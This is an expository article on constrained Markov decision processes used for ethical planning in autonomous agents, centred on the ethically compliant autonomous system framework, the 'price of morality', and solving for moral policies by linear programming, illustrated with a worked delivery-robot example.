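# Constrained Markov decision processes for ethical decision-making, and the price of morality

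## Background: choosing actions over time under a limit

A constrained Markov decision process is a mathematical model of an agent that makes a sequence of choices. The agent has to do a task as well as possible while keeping another measure of its behaviour, called the cost, within a set limit on average. The model comes from operations research, the branch of applied mathematics that deals with running large systems, and engineers used it for road repair and data traffic long before anyone applied it to morals. In machine ethics, the study of how to make machines behave ethically, the task might be to deliver a parcel, and the cost might measure harm to people or neglect of a duty. The best known version is the "ethically compliant autonomous system" (ECAS) from *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2021), which joins a model of the task to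 a separate moral requirement on the agent's whole plan of action. Meeting that requirement can make the agent worse at its task, and the paper calls this loss the "price of morality".

### A robot with two blocks to cross

For example, a delivery robot has to cross block 1 and then block 2, after which it waits at its goal forever. On each block, it can take a quick shortcut that disturbs the people there or a slow detour that disturbs nobody.

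A Markov decision process (MDP) describes such a problem using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. The *states* are the situations the agent can be in, here block 1, block 2 and the goal. The *actions* are its options in each state, here the shortcut or the detour. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each next state after a given action in a given state. This robot's moves are certain, since either action on block 1 leads to block 2 and either action on block 2 leads to the goal, but a robot on a slippery floor would sometimes end up beside the spot it aimed for. "Markov" refers to the assumption that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. Each action also earns a *reward*, a number that measures how good the action is for the task. The robot's rewards are negative or zero because they represent the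 time and energy it uses. The shortcut earns −2 on block 1 and −1 on block 2, the detour earns −6 on either block, and waiting at the goal earns 0.

A *policy* is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly with probabilities ("shortcut three times in ten"). To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole run, and the usual score is the *value*: the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. A discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, sets how much less. A reward that arrives t steps from now counts γ to the power t times its face value, which also keeps the sum finite when the run never ends. In symbols, the value of a policy π from a state s is

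$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right],$$

where r_t is the reward at step t and the expectation averages over whatever is random in the world or in the policy. The robot's discount factor is 0.9, so anything that happens on block 2 counts for nine tenths.

A second set of numbers, kept separate from the rewards, measures the disturbance to people on the pavement: a penalty of 2 for the shortcut on block 1, 1 for the shortcut on block 2, and 0 for a detour. Discounting works the same way for penalties as for rewards. The robot has two options on each of two blocks, so it has four fixed policies, meaning policies without randomness.

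| Policy | Value | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9 | 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9 |
| First shortcut only | −2 + 0.9 × (−6) = −7.4 | 2 |
| Second shortcut only | −6 + 0.9 × (−1) = −6.9 | 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 |
| Both detours | −6 + 0.9 × (−6) = −11.4 | 0 |

If only the task matters, the robot should take both shortcuts. In a problem this small one can read that off the table. In a large one the standard tool is dynamic programming, which Richard Bellman worked out systematically in the 1950s and which rests on the equation

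$$V^*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s')].$$

Here T is the transition probability and R is the reward. The best value in a state comes from the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and discounted value of the next state. We solve the equation backwards, starting with block 2, where the better option is worth −1. On block 1, the shortcut is then worth −2 + 0.9 × (−1) = −2.9 and the detour is worth −6.9, so the shortcut is better there too.

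Looking ahead made no difference in this case, because the robot reaches block 2 whatever it does on block 1, but it usually does. Feinberg and Shwartz, in *Introduction*, the opening chapter of the *Handbook of Markov Decision Processes*, explain that MDPs are needed because a decision brings an immediate gain or loss and also changes what happens later, so the choice with the largest immediate profit may be a poor one. For example, a robot that skips its charging station saves a minute but may run out of power later. The delivery robot needs to consider its two decisions together only when a limit on disturbance to people covers both.

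### Adding the limit

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) is an MDP with one or more extra costs and a ceiling on each. With a single cost, the problem is to

$$\text{maximise } V^\pi(d) \quad \text{subject to} \quad C^\pi(d) \le L,$$

where C is the expected discounted cost of policy π, L is the limit, and d is the start distribution, which gives the probability of beginning in each state. The blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* sets the problem up with several reward functions, one to maximise and the rest each with a floor, which is the same thing with the signs turned round. Its examples are everyday ones, such as a government that wants to slow a virus without stopping the economy, or the software of a self-driving car, which has to be safe as well as quick and comfortable.

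If the delivery robot has a limit of 2, taking both shortcuts exceeds it, at 2.9. The other three fixed policies are within the limit, and the best of them for the task is taking only the second shortcut, with a value of −6.9. Taking only the first shortcut is worse than taking only the second under any limit, because it is slower and disturbs people more.

The robot can do better than −6.9 if it randomises. Suppose it always takes the shortcut on block 2 and takes the one on block 1 with probability 0.55. Its expected penalty is 0.55 × 2 + 0.9 = 2, exactly the limit, and its value rises to −4.7. An ordinary MDP never requires randomising, because some fixed policy is always at least as good as any random one. In a CMDP, the best policy may have to randomise, because this lets the agent use up an allowance that no fixed policy uses exactly. According to the same post, it is hard to get people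 to accept randomisation in many applications, because a random decision is hard to explain or take responsibility for.

The start distribution also matters more in a constrained MDP than in an ordinary one, where one policy is best from every starting point. Suppose the robot begins half of its runs on block 1 and half on block 2, with the limit still at 2. Taking both shortcuts then has an expected penalty of 0.5 × 2.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.95, which is within the limit, although a run that begins on block 1 disturbs people just as much as before. The limit applies to an average over runs, so whoever sets it has to decide which runs to include.

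Working backwards no longer solves the problem either. Dynamic programming settles block 2 first, without regard to block 1, so it cannot divide one allowance between them. Feinberg and Shwartz note that problems with constraints usually resist direct dynamic programming and that linear programming and related methods suit them better. Those methods look for the best "occupancy measures", the expected discounted number of times a policy takes each action in each state. Bellman's principle of optimality holds that, from any state an optimal plan reaches, the rest of the plan is also optimal. *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996) shows that limits on expected frequencies can produce a problem whose only optimal policy violates this principle.

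For example, suppose we change the robot's limit slightly, to 0.9. The best policy from block 1 is then to detour and take the second shortcut, which brings the total discounted penalty to exactly 0.9. But if the problem starts at block 2 with the same limit, that shortcut exceeds it, because its penalty is no longer discounted and counts as 1. So the right action on block 2 depends on which block we start counting penalties from.

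### Where the model came from

Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, traces the study of MDPs with additional constraints to one chapter of a 1970 book by Cyrus Derman. Derman had shown that, for a broad class of models, at least one optimal policy under constraints is stationary, meaning that its rule does not change with time. *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, an early follow-up, gave an algorithm that also covers processes that can settle into several separate groups of states. The standard reference is Altman's later book, *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (1999), which treats a single controller with several objectives who minimises one cost while keeping the others under fixed bounds.

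Altman's own examples are delays, lost data and throughput, and communication networks were a main use of the theory. According to *Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes*, early work on these networks maximised traffic subject to limits on delay. Altman explains in *Applications of Markov Decision Processes in Communication Networks* that the problem became harder once voice, video and data shared a network, because each kind of call needs its own bounds on delay and loss. Deciding which calls to admit therefore means respecting several limits at once.

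An early practical success was the system described in *A Statewide Pavement Management System* (Golabi, Kulkarni and Way, 1982), which chose maintenance policies for Arizona's 7,400 miles of highway. In its first year, 1980–81, it saved 14 million dollars, almost a third of the state's preservation budget. According to the abstract of *20/30 Hindsight*, a later article on the same system, a Markov process describes how traffic and weather wear the pavement down and how far repairs at each level of funding restore it, and linear programming finds the cheapest way to keep the network at specified standards. Arizona fixed the standard and minimised the cost of meeting it, rather than putting a dollar price on bad roads and adding that to the total. Someone who thinks a robot should cause other people no discomfort for the sake of speed, or only a limited amount, can use the same approach.

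### Why ethics needs whole policies

Some moral rules can be enforced simply by sorting actions into permitted and forbidden ones and letting the robot choose freely among the permitted. A limit on accumulated disturbance cannot be enforced this way, because whether an action is acceptable depends on the rest of the policy. With a limit of 2, for example, the delivery robot can take the shortcut on block 2 if it went around block 1, but not if it cut through block 1, because either shortcut is acceptable alone but the two together exceed the limit.

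Following even an absolute prohibition can require planning ahead. Suppose a robot must never enter a playground, and it turns into a lane whose only exit crosses one. Each move down the lane is permitted, until the robot reaches the end and has no permitted move left. The mistake was turning into the lane, but a check of only the next action would have allowed that turn.

Ronald Arkin's "ethical governor" is the best known system that checks actions one at a time. In *Governing lethal behavior*, Arkin (2008) set out the thinking behind an ethical control system meant to keep armed robots' use of lethal force within the laws of war and the rules of engagement. The US Army funded the research. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that carries it out. When the software proposes to fire, the governor checks the proposal against a stored list of prohibitions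 and obligations. It allows the shot only if no prohibition applies and some obligation calls for it, and only after weighing the likely collateral damage. Otherwise it blocks the action and notifies the robot's planning software, which can look for an alternative.

Svegliato and colleagues call this approach myopic because it considers only the immediate reaction at each step, whereas theirs plans the whole sequence of actions. In the delivery robot example, a governor that compares each action separately with the limit of 2 allows both shortcuts, since neither exceeds it, and the total penalty comes to 2.9. If the governor also keeps a running tally, it allows the shortcut on block 1, which uses up the allowance, and then blocks the one on block 2, for a value of −7.4 and a penalty of 2. A planner restricted to fixed policies would have chosen only the second shortcut, with a value of −6.9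 and a penalty of 0.9, and so delivered the parcel sooner with less than half the disturbance. The governor would make the same choice if it blocked any single action with a penalty above 1, but finding that threshold requires solving the planning problem first.

The governor still has advantages. It needs no forecast, and engineers can add it to a robot without changing its other software. A planner needs transition probabilities and penalties in advance, and if those are wrong, its guarantee is worth little. Checking single actions also suits Arkin's application better than it suits parcel delivery, because one unlawful shot is a grave wrong whatever the robot does afterwards. The case for planning is strongest where small wrongs add up, or where an early choice removes the decent options later.

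*Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) also extends a framework for single decisions to planning, using a variant of the MDP. In the original framework, an agent imagines each possible outcome of an action and checks whether it would then regret having missed an ethically better one.

The ECAS work began with *An Integrated Approach to Moral Autonomous Systems* (Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein, 2020), a two-page paper at a European conference in late summer 2020. It already contained the main definitions, under the name "moral autonomous systems", and described a simulated robot that crossed a library while trying to stay quiet and keep its distance from people. The full paper followed in February 2021, with the present name and three ethical theories instead of one. In May 2021, *Ethically Compliant Planning within Moral Communities* (Nashed, Svegliato and Zilberstein, 2021) extended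 the approach to theories that require the agent to explicitly consider how others fare.

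## Separating the task from the ethics: moral, immoral and amoral policies

An ethically compliant autonomous system (ECAS) has three parts, written ⟨D, E, ρ⟩: a task model, an ethical context and a moral principle. Svegliato and colleagues introduced this definition in their 2020 paper and kept it in 2021. The task model D contains the information the agent needs to do its job, and in their work it is an MDP. The ethical context E contains the information needed to judge the agent's behaviour, such as a list of states it must never enter, or a list of duties with a penalty for neglecting each one. The moral principle ρ is a function that classifies a whole policy as moral or immoral.

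The system then looks for the policy that solves

$$\underset{\pi \in \Pi}{\text{maximise}} \;\; V^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad \rho(\pi),$$

where Π is the set of all policies and the condition means that ρ labels π moral. The solution is the *optimal moral policy*, the one that is best for the task among those that pass. If no policy passes, the authors call the system unrealizable.

For the delivery robot, D consists of the two blocks and the goal, the moves between them, the rewards and the discount factor. E consists of one duty, not to disturb people, the penalties of 2 and 1 for the shortcuts, and a tolerance, which is the maximum total expected penalty allowed. Under the moral principle, a policy is moral if its total expected penalty is no higher than the tolerance. Because the tolerance is part of E, someone can tighten it without changing the principle.

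The two papers differ on who supplies these parts. In the 2020 paper, an engineer chooses the form of the task model and an ethicist chooses the form of the ethical context. In the 2021 paper, "a developer" chooses everything, including the moral principle. Nashed and colleagues later argued that these roles are not enough, because finding out whom a system affects and what those people value takes meetings with them and expertise that AI researchers mostly lack. They consider crowdsourced surveys of moral opinion too general to help with a particular application. In the robot example, somebody would have to talk to the residents of both blocks for the numbers 2 and 1 to be meaningful.

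### Why the authors keep the parts separate

Svegliato and colleagues wanted a general-purpose, modular and interpretable method. They argue that the usual alternative, adjusting the rewards until the agent behaves acceptably, mixes the task and the ethics in one number and makes the agent's behaviour hard to predict.

The method is general because the definition places few restrictions on the task model or the moral principle. The task model can be an MDP, a model in which the agent sees only part of its situation, or one in which several agents act at once. The moral principle can be any function that sorts policies into two groups. But whether a computer can solve the resulting problem in reasonable time depends on the form of the principle.

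Modularity means that one can change the ethics without changing the task, or the reverse. The driving experiments used one city map with three ethical frameworks, each with several settings. The separation is not complete, because the ethical context refers to states in the task model, so those states have to record whatever the ethics needs. Each road state in the driving model, for example, records whether pedestrian traffic is light or heavy. Journey times in the experiments depend on distance, speed and turns but not on pedestrians, so the supposedly amoral model includes pedestrian traffic only for the sake of the ethics. An engineer who modelled only the journey would have left it out, and an ethicist could not then have written a rule about it.

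Changing the task model can also change whether a policy is moral, even if the ethical context stays the same. For example, under a tolerance of 2, taking both shortcuts is immoral if every run starts on block 1 but moral if half of the runs start on block 2.

"Interpretable" here means that the ethical part describes the agent's behaviour and surroundings. A resident of block 1 can compare its penalty of 2 with block 2's penalty of 1 and say that the 2 is too low. The 2020 paper also lists being "explicit" as a benefit, because without a common objective, fewer value judgements are hidden in how the designer traded speed against harm. But Nashed and colleagues concede that it is still hard to predict exactly which policy a moral principle will produce, and they say that interpretability needs work.

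*Deontically Constrained Policy Improvement in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) makes a similar split. It uses the reward for the agent's mission and a separate constraint, written in a logic of probabilities and time, for the norm the agent must respect. The paper is motivated partly by the finding that no single reward number can capture some common goals.

### Two regions of policies

A moral principle divides the set of all policies into a moral region and an immoral region. The table shows where the robot's four fixed policies fall under two tolerances.

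| Policy | Value | Expected penalty | Tolerance 1.9 | Tolerance 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both shortcuts | −2.9 | 2.9 | immoral | moral |
| First shortcut only | −7.4 | 2 | immoral | moral |
| Second shortcut only | −6.9 | 0.9 | moral | moral |
| Both detours | −11.4 | 0 | moral | moral |

With a tolerance of 1.9, the best fixed policy in the moral region is to take only the second shortcut. Its value is 4 lower than that of taking both, and the price of morality measures this kind of loss.

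The robot can also choose at random, taking the shortcut on block 1 with probability p and the one on block 2 with probability q. We can picture the set of all policies as a square with the four fixed policies at its corners. The expected penalty is 2p + 0.9q. With a tolerance of 1.9, a policy is moral if 2p + 0.9q ≤ 1.9 and immoral otherwise, so the line 2p + 0.9q = 1.9 divides the square, with the both-detours corner on the moral side. The value is −11.4 + 4p + 4.5q, which rises towards the both-shortcuts corner, so the best moral policy lies on the line. It takes the first shortcut half the time and the second every time, for a value of −4.9.

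The moral label doesn't come in degrees. Under a tolerance of 1.9, detouring twice, which disturbs nobody, is moral, and so is the random policy, whose penalty is exactly 1.9. If that policy takes the first shortcut with probability 0.51 instead of 0.5, its penalty rises to 1.92 and it becomes immoral. Under a tolerance of 3, taking only the first shortcut is moral, even though taking only the second is quicker and less disturbing. The principle doesn't rank the policies that satisfy it, and the objective ranks them only by how well they do the task.

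### What "amoral" means

A policy is moral if it satisfies the ethical principle and immoral if it does not. An amoral policy is found by maximising value and ignoring the ethics, so the optimal amoral policy can turn out to be either moral or immoral. The text of the 2021 paper notes this, although its diagram places the policy in the immoral region.

For the robot, the optimal amoral policy is to take both shortcuts, whatever the tolerance. This policy is immoral when the tolerance is 1.9. When the tolerance is 3, the moral region is the whole square, because no policy can accumulate more than 2.9. Taking both shortcuts is then moral, and it is also the optimal moral policy because it is the best policy overall. This suggests an easy first step for a developer, which is to solve the task without the ethics and check whether the resulting policy satisfies the principle. If it does, the developer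 doesn't need to solve the constrained problem.

Nashed and colleagues give an example from traffic, in which two lanes merge into one and a car with right of way can carry on or let another car in. The optimal amoral policy is always to carry on. Under a moral principle modelled on the Golden Rule, that policy is acceptable at a tolerance of 0.48 or above. Under one modelled on act utilitarianism, which is based on the combined welfare of everyone involved, it is acceptable only at 3.80 or above. Both principles judge the same policy, but the two tolerances measure different things, so the numbers aren't comparable. Nashed and colleagues add that letting the other car in isn't always the ethical choice, because that depends on the situation and the ethical framework.

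*Moral Rebel Agents* (Muñoz-Avila, Aha and Rizzo, 2026), which compares five designs for a simulated rescue vehicle, uses "amoral" in a similar sense. Its amoral agent goes straight to the victim its user has named, entering hazardous areas only where they lie on the direct route, and ignores anyone else it could save. Earlier work called such agents "compliant", but the paper uses "amoral" because they are distinguished by their lack of moral reasoning.

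An agent that stays within the rules by luck may stop doing so when circumstances change. Suppose the tolerance is 3, a school opens on block 2, and somebody raises the penalty there from 1 to 3. Taking both shortcuts now has an expected penalty of 2 + 0.9 × 3 = 4.7, which exceeds the tolerance. A robot that plans with the penalties will change its route, but one that ignores them will keep going past the school.

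### Whether a policy that passes deserves the word "moral"

Calling a policy "moral" seems to claim more than calling it "within the limit". In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask when an engineer is entitled to call a system moral. They write about reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a policy from rewards by trial and error, but the question applies equally to an agent that plans. Metanormative theory is the part of philosophy that studies what different kinds of norms, such as those of morality and self-interest, have in common. Knoks and Slavkovik draw from it the requirement that any description of an AI system as moral must reduce to recognised moral categories, such as right and wrong or good and bad.

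Good and bad work differently from right and wrong. Berker (2022), in *The Deontic, the Evaluative, and the Fitting*, lists several contrasts, the most obvious being that good and bad come in degrees while the categories of duty do not. One outcome can be better than another, or very good, but no action is "more required" than another or "somewhat forbidden". Knoks and Slavkovik also treat right and wrong as not coming in degrees. Rewards are numbers, so they can express how good or bad a step is, but they can't directly express that it is right or wrong.

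Knoks and Slavkovik suppose that an agent's ordinary reward represents its self-interest. The policy that earns the most reward is then the best one for the agent, and in that sense the right one. They argue that morality is a separate domain with a similar structure, so it needs its own reward function, and the most moral policy is the one that maximises that function. Without one, they argue, there is no principled basis for calling a system's behaviour moral or immoral. They think that most work in this area has an agent maximise some non-moral reward under ethical constraints, and they pick one experiment as representative.

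*Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration* (Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment with the video game Pac-Man. A player gets 10 points for each dot, 500 for clearing the maze and 200 for eating a ghost that is temporarily harmless. The researchers decided that eating ghosts was unethical. They gave the agent 100 demonstrations of games in which the player avoided ghosts, with occasional random errors, but didn't tell it the rule. The agent inferred a reward function that would explain the demonstrations and learned a "constrained" policy from it. It also learned an ordinary policy from the game's own points. A third component chose between the two policies at every step, using a weight that set how much obeying the constraint counted relative to points. The agent ate many ghosts with a weight of up to 0.215 and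 almost none with a weight above 0.22.

Knoks and Slavkovik object that the reward function behind the constrained policy isn't a moral one. It assigns about −971 to eating a ghost on the paper's scale, but it also assigns 55 to clearing the maze and about 3 to each dot, because the demonstrators were trying to win as well as to spare the ghosts. They argue that we can't apply moral categories to the policy at all, since the reward function mixes moral penalties with points.

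That criticism of the Pac-Man agent is fair, but much of it does not apply to an ECAS. The Pac-Man agent has no fixed limit on ghosts, only a weight, and its penalties are mixed up with the task. The delivery robot has a limit, and its penalties measure only disturbance to people. Reversing the sign of those penalties gives the sort of separate moral reward function that Knoks and Slavkovik ask for.

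The tolerance remains in dispute. On this account, the most moral policy for the robot is to take both detours, because it has the lowest penalty. An ECAS with a tolerance of 0 also requires both detours, but with a tolerance of 1.9 it accepts the second shortcut as well. Because the label "moral" either applies to a policy or doesn't, somebody has to choose a cutoff on the penalty scale, and the penalties give no reason to prefer 1.9 to 0.8. One could defend a tolerance above zero by arguing that morality doesn't forbid every small nuisance, which seems right to most of us, but that moral argument has to come from outside the model.

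Knoks and Slavkovik do not object to constrained maximisation itself. They consider it a strength of the Pac-Man agent that it has a goal besides acting morally. They also discuss a method by Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues that ranks several values and maximises them in strict order. If the agent's own achievement always came last, they write, the agent would be choosing "the most rational policy among the moral ones". An ECAS does the same, apart from the tolerance. They also say that their test shouldn't be decisive.

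A defender of ECAS can reply that its label is relative, since by definition a policy is moral or immoral *within an ethical context*. Knoks and Slavkovik describe a neighbouring field, the study of norms among groups of software agents, in which researchers stipulate a set of norms as moral and call behaviour moral if it complies with them. They grant that this gives clear criteria but doubt that it matches how philosophers understand morality.

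The reply works, but it limits what the label means. The definition of a moral principle allows any function from policies to the two labels, including one that approves every policy, as the robot's principle does when the tolerance is 3. The mathematics also isn't specific to ethics. Arizona's highway planners looked for the best policy among those that met a standard for road surfaces. *MoralityGym* (2026), a benchmark for the moral behaviour of agents that act over many steps, defines the same kind of region, the policies whose costs all stay within their bounds, and calls those policies "feasible (safe)". A region of policies is moral only if there are good moral reasons for the principle that defines it.

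Another of Berker's contrasts shows a weakness in the robot's principle. He argues that whether an action is permitted depends on what else the agent could do, while its goodness does not. (Knoks and Slavkovik, who take their list of contrasts from him, reverse this one by mistake.) Suppose that block 2 gains a new lane that is as quick as the shortcut and disturbs nobody. Taking only the second shortcut still has a penalty of 0.9, so it remains moral under a tolerance of 1.9. The lane and the shortcut earn the same reward, so the planner may return either. Yet most people would say that disturbing the neighbours for no gain is wrong. The act-utilitarian principle from Nashed and colleagues can avoid this problem, because it compares each action with the alternatives and requires it to come within a tolerance of the best available for everyone.

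### Compliance is only as good as what people put in

In the ethics statement of their 2021 paper, Svegliato and colleagues write that defining an ECAS doesn't ensure perfect compliance in the real world, because its quality depends on the accuracy of the task model, the ethical framework and the ethical context. For instance, suppose the school opens on block 2 but nobody updates the penalty. With a tolerance of 1.9, the program still gives the second shortcut a penalty of 0.9 and labels it moral, although the true penalty is 2.7.

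Omissions from a model are harder to notice than wrong numbers in it. Nashed and colleagues describe a meal planner that finds the most nutritious diet but ignores the user's allergies, religion, budget and cooking skills. The diet is optimal within the model but useless to the user. They think such gaps matter especially in ethics, because ethical decisions involve an unusually wide range of considerations and the people judging the result can see all of them. Engineers know a good deal about the errors of approximate algorithms, but much less about the errors that come from choosing what to leave out of a model.

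The ethics statement recommends continual feedback from a wide range of people who deal with the system. If those people disagree, the developer can perhaps combine several moral principles and require a policy to satisfy all of them. Each added principle shrinks the moral region. The statement also recommends documentation, so if a car's ethical framework considers pedestrians but not wildlife, the owner's manual should mention it. Finally, it warns developers against deliberately choosing a system because it is easy to implement.

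## Finding the best moral policy by linear programming

A developer who has chosen a task model, an ethical context and a moral principle still has to find the optimal moral policy. Trying every policy is impossible, because the robot can take each shortcut with any probability between 0 and 1. Svegliato and colleagues turn the search into a linear programme, a problem of maximising a weighted sum of unknown numbers while keeping other weighted sums of those numbers equal to, or within, given amounts. For example, a factory might use a linear programme to decide how much of each product to make from limited stocks of material.

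Using the policy's probabilities as the unknowns rarely gives weighted sums. For example, if the robot's choice on block 1 affected whether it reached block 2, the expected penalty from block 2 would contain one probability multiplied by another. We can avoid such products by instead using how often the agent does each thing as the unknowns.

### Occupancy measures

The occupancy measure μ(s, a) of a policy is the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s:

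$$\mu(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \,\mathbf{1}(s_t = s,\ a_t = a)\right].$$

The term in bold is 1 if the agent is in state s and takes action a at step t, and 0 otherwise.

The delivery robot is on block 1 at step 0, so its occupancies there, for the shortcut and the detour, add up to 1. It is on block 2 at step 1, so its occupancies there add up to 0.9. From step 2 onwards it waits at the goal, which contributes 0.81 + 0.729 + … = 8.1. The total is 10, or 1/(1 − γ), under every policy. Some authors multiply each occupancy by 1 − γ so that the total is 1. On that scale, the robot spends 10% of its discounted time on block 1, 9% on block 2 and 81% at the goal.

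To get a policy's value, we multiply each occupancy by the reward for that action and add up the results. The expected penalty works the same way. Both are therefore weighted sums of the occupancies, which is what a linear programme requires. For an MDP without any ethics, the programme is

$$\max_{\mu} \; \sum_{s,a} \mu(s,a) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s')\,R(s,a,s')$$

subject to

$$\sum_{a} \mu(s',a) = d(s') + \gamma \sum_{s,a} T(s,a,s')\,\mu(s,a) \;\text{ for every } s', \qquad \mu(s,a) \ge 0.$$

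(The version printed in the 2021 paper leaves the transition probability T out of the objective. This must be a slip, because an action with two possible outcomes would then earn the rewards of both.)

The equations in the second line, called flow equations, require each state's occupancy to equal the probability of starting there plus the discounted flow into it from all states, including itself. For example, the goal's occupancy of 8.1 consists of 0.81 from block 2 and 7.29 from the goal itself. Without these equations, a solver could set all occupancies to zero and report a perfect value of 0, even though the robot must always be in some state.

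Once the solver has found the best occupancies, we recover the policy by division:

$$\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \mu(s,a')}.$$

The probability of an action in a state is that action's share of the state's occupancy. For example, if block 2 has a total occupancy of 0.9 and the shortcut accounts for all of it, the robot always takes the shortcut from block 2.

A policy of this form depends only on the current state. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* explains why an agent with a memory can't do better. For any policy, including one that uses the past, applying the division above to its occupancies gives a memoryless policy with the same occupancies, and therefore the same value and expected penalty.

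For example, suppose the robot tosses a coin before each run and takes only the first shortcut on heads and only the second on tails. Its occupancies for the two shortcuts are 0.5 and 0.45. The memoryless copy tosses a separate coin on each block. Both have a value of −7.15 and an expected penalty of 1.45. But the original always takes exactly one shortcut, whereas the copy takes both in a quarter of its runs and neither in another quarter. Memory can therefore still matter to someone who cares which actions happen in the same run, because occupancies do not record this.

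### From moral principle to policy

In the method Svegliato and colleagues describe, the developer rewrites the moral principle as a constraint on the occupancies, checks whether the constraint is linear, adds it to the programme above, and gives the result to a solver.

For the robot with a tolerance of 1.9, let x₁ and x₂ be the occupancies of the shortcuts on blocks 1 and 2, and y₁ and y₂ those of the detours. The moral principle becomes 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 1.9. This is a weighted sum with an upper limit, so it is linear, and the whole programme is

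$$\begin{aligned} \text{maximise} \quad & -2x_1 - 6y_1 - x_2 - 6y_2 \\ \text{subject to} \quad & x_1 + y_1 = 1, \quad x_2 + y_2 = 0.9, \\ & 2x_1 + x_2 \le 1.9, \quad \text{all unknowns} \ge 0. \end{aligned}$$

The goal has an occupancy of 8.1 whatever the robot does, and waiting there earns nothing, so we can leave it out.

We can solve this programme by hand. We start with the detour on both blocks, which has a value of −11.4 and no penalty. On block 2, moving one unit of occupancy from the detour to the shortcut gains 5 and adds 1 to the penalty. On block 1, it gains 4 and adds 2, or only 2 gained per unit of penalty, so the robot should use its tolerance on block 2 first. Moving all 0.9 of the occupancy there to the shortcut uses 0.9 of the tolerance and leaves 1, which is enough to move 0.5 of the occupancy on block 1. The value is then −11.4 + 4.5 + 2 = −4.9. Dividing each action's occupancy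 by the total for its block gives the policy, which always takes the shortcut on block 2 and takes it with probability 0.5 on block 1. The best fixed policy gets only −6.9.

Some moral principles are not linear. Suppose the residents object mainly to runs that disturb both blocks, and ask that at most one run in ten does so. For a memoryless policy, the probability of taking both shortcuts in one run is x₁ × x₂/0.9, which must be at most 0.1. One good policy always takes the second shortcut and takes the first with probability 0.1, for a value of −6.5. Another always takes the first and takes the second with probability 0.1, for a value of −6.95. Every small change to this second policy that respects the limit makes it worse, so a solver that works by small improvements may stop there and miss the better one. This cannot happen in a linear programme, where any solution that small changes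 cannot improve is the best overall.

The three ethical theories in the 2021 paper all give linear constraints. For these, Svegliato and colleagues suggest the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programmes, or the related criss-cross algorithm. They expect that utilitarianism and Kantianism may need nonlinear constraints and nonlinear solvers.

### What Theorem 1 establishes

The first of the four steps relies on Theorem 1 in the paper, which states that any moral principle can be expressed as a constraint on the occupancy measures of a policy. The proof, given as a sketch, treats a principle as a condition on the policy and replaces the policy wherever it appears with a formula in the occupancies. If the policy is random, the formula is the division given above. If it is fixed, the formula picks the action with the largest share. The result is a condition on the occupancies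 alone.

The sketch doesn't cover states the agent never visits. If every run starts on block 2, both occupancies on block 1 are zero and the division becomes 0/0. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* allows any choice of action in such a state, which is harmless if we care only about value and expected penalty. But the ECAS definition allows a moral principle to be any function of the policy, including one that rules out a policy for what it would do on block 1 if the agent got there. Two policies that differ only on block 1 have identical occupancies, so no constraint on occupancies can distinguish them. The theorem therefore holds only if the principle doesn't depend on what the policy does in states the agent never reaches, or if the agent has some chance of reaching every state.

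In the driving experiments, each trip starts at a single location, so roads that the car never takes have zero occupancy. If roadworks force the car onto one of them, its behaviour there is arbitrary. The price of morality, which compares policies in every state, is also undefined until someone specifies what the policy does in these states. A developer can give every state a small probability of being the starting state, but that changes the average to which the tolerance applies. Solving a new programme from wherever the car ends up avoids that problem, but someone then has to decide how much of the tolerance is left.

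The formula for fixed policies is a bigger problem. It picks the action with the largest share, which recovers the policy correctly if the solution is fixed but rounds it if the solution is random. With a tolerance of 2.4, the best policy takes the first shortcut with probability 0.75. Rounding raises that probability to 1 and the penalty to 2.9, which is over the limit. The table shows the effect at several tolerances, and in every row the second shortcut is taken with probability 1.

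| Tolerance | Probability of first shortcut | Value | Value of best fixed policy | Penalty after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0 | −6.9 | −6.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.7 | 0.4 | −5.3 | −6.9 | 0.9 |
| 1.9 | 0.5 | −4.9 | −6.9 | 0.9 or 2.9 (a tie) |
| 2.4 | 0.75 | −3.9 | −6.9 | 2.9 |
| 2.9 | 1 | −2.9 | −2.9 | 2.9 |

At a tolerance of 1.7, the rounded policy is acceptable but leaves nearly half the allowance unused. At 1.9, whether it is moral depends on how the software breaks ties. Svegliato and colleagues evidently kept random policies in their experiments, since one of their cars chooses its speed on the first road "with some probability". A developer who wants a fixed policy should search for one directly, or at least recompute the expected penalty after rounding.

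### Why the best policy may be random

Without a limit on the expected penalty, some fixed policy is always among the best. The flow equations confine the occupancies to a region with flat sides whose corners are fixed policies, and a weighted sum over such a region always reaches its maximum at a corner. The robot's region is a rectangle. A limit on the expected penalty cuts through the region and makes new corners where the cut crosses an edge. Each point on an edge is a mixture of the two fixed policies at the ends of that edge. The robot's best policy at a tolerance of 1.9 is one of these new corners, halfway between taking both shortcuts and taking only the second.

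The same geometry restricts how much randomness an agent needs. If a linear programme has a best solution, it has one with at most as many nonzero unknowns as there are equations and limits combined. The robot has three states, counting the goal, so it has three flow equations and one limit, which allow four nonzero occupancies. Each state the robot visits has at least one, which leaves one extra, so the robot needs to randomise in at most one state. In general, an agent needs to randomise in at most as many states as it has limits, even if it has a million states.

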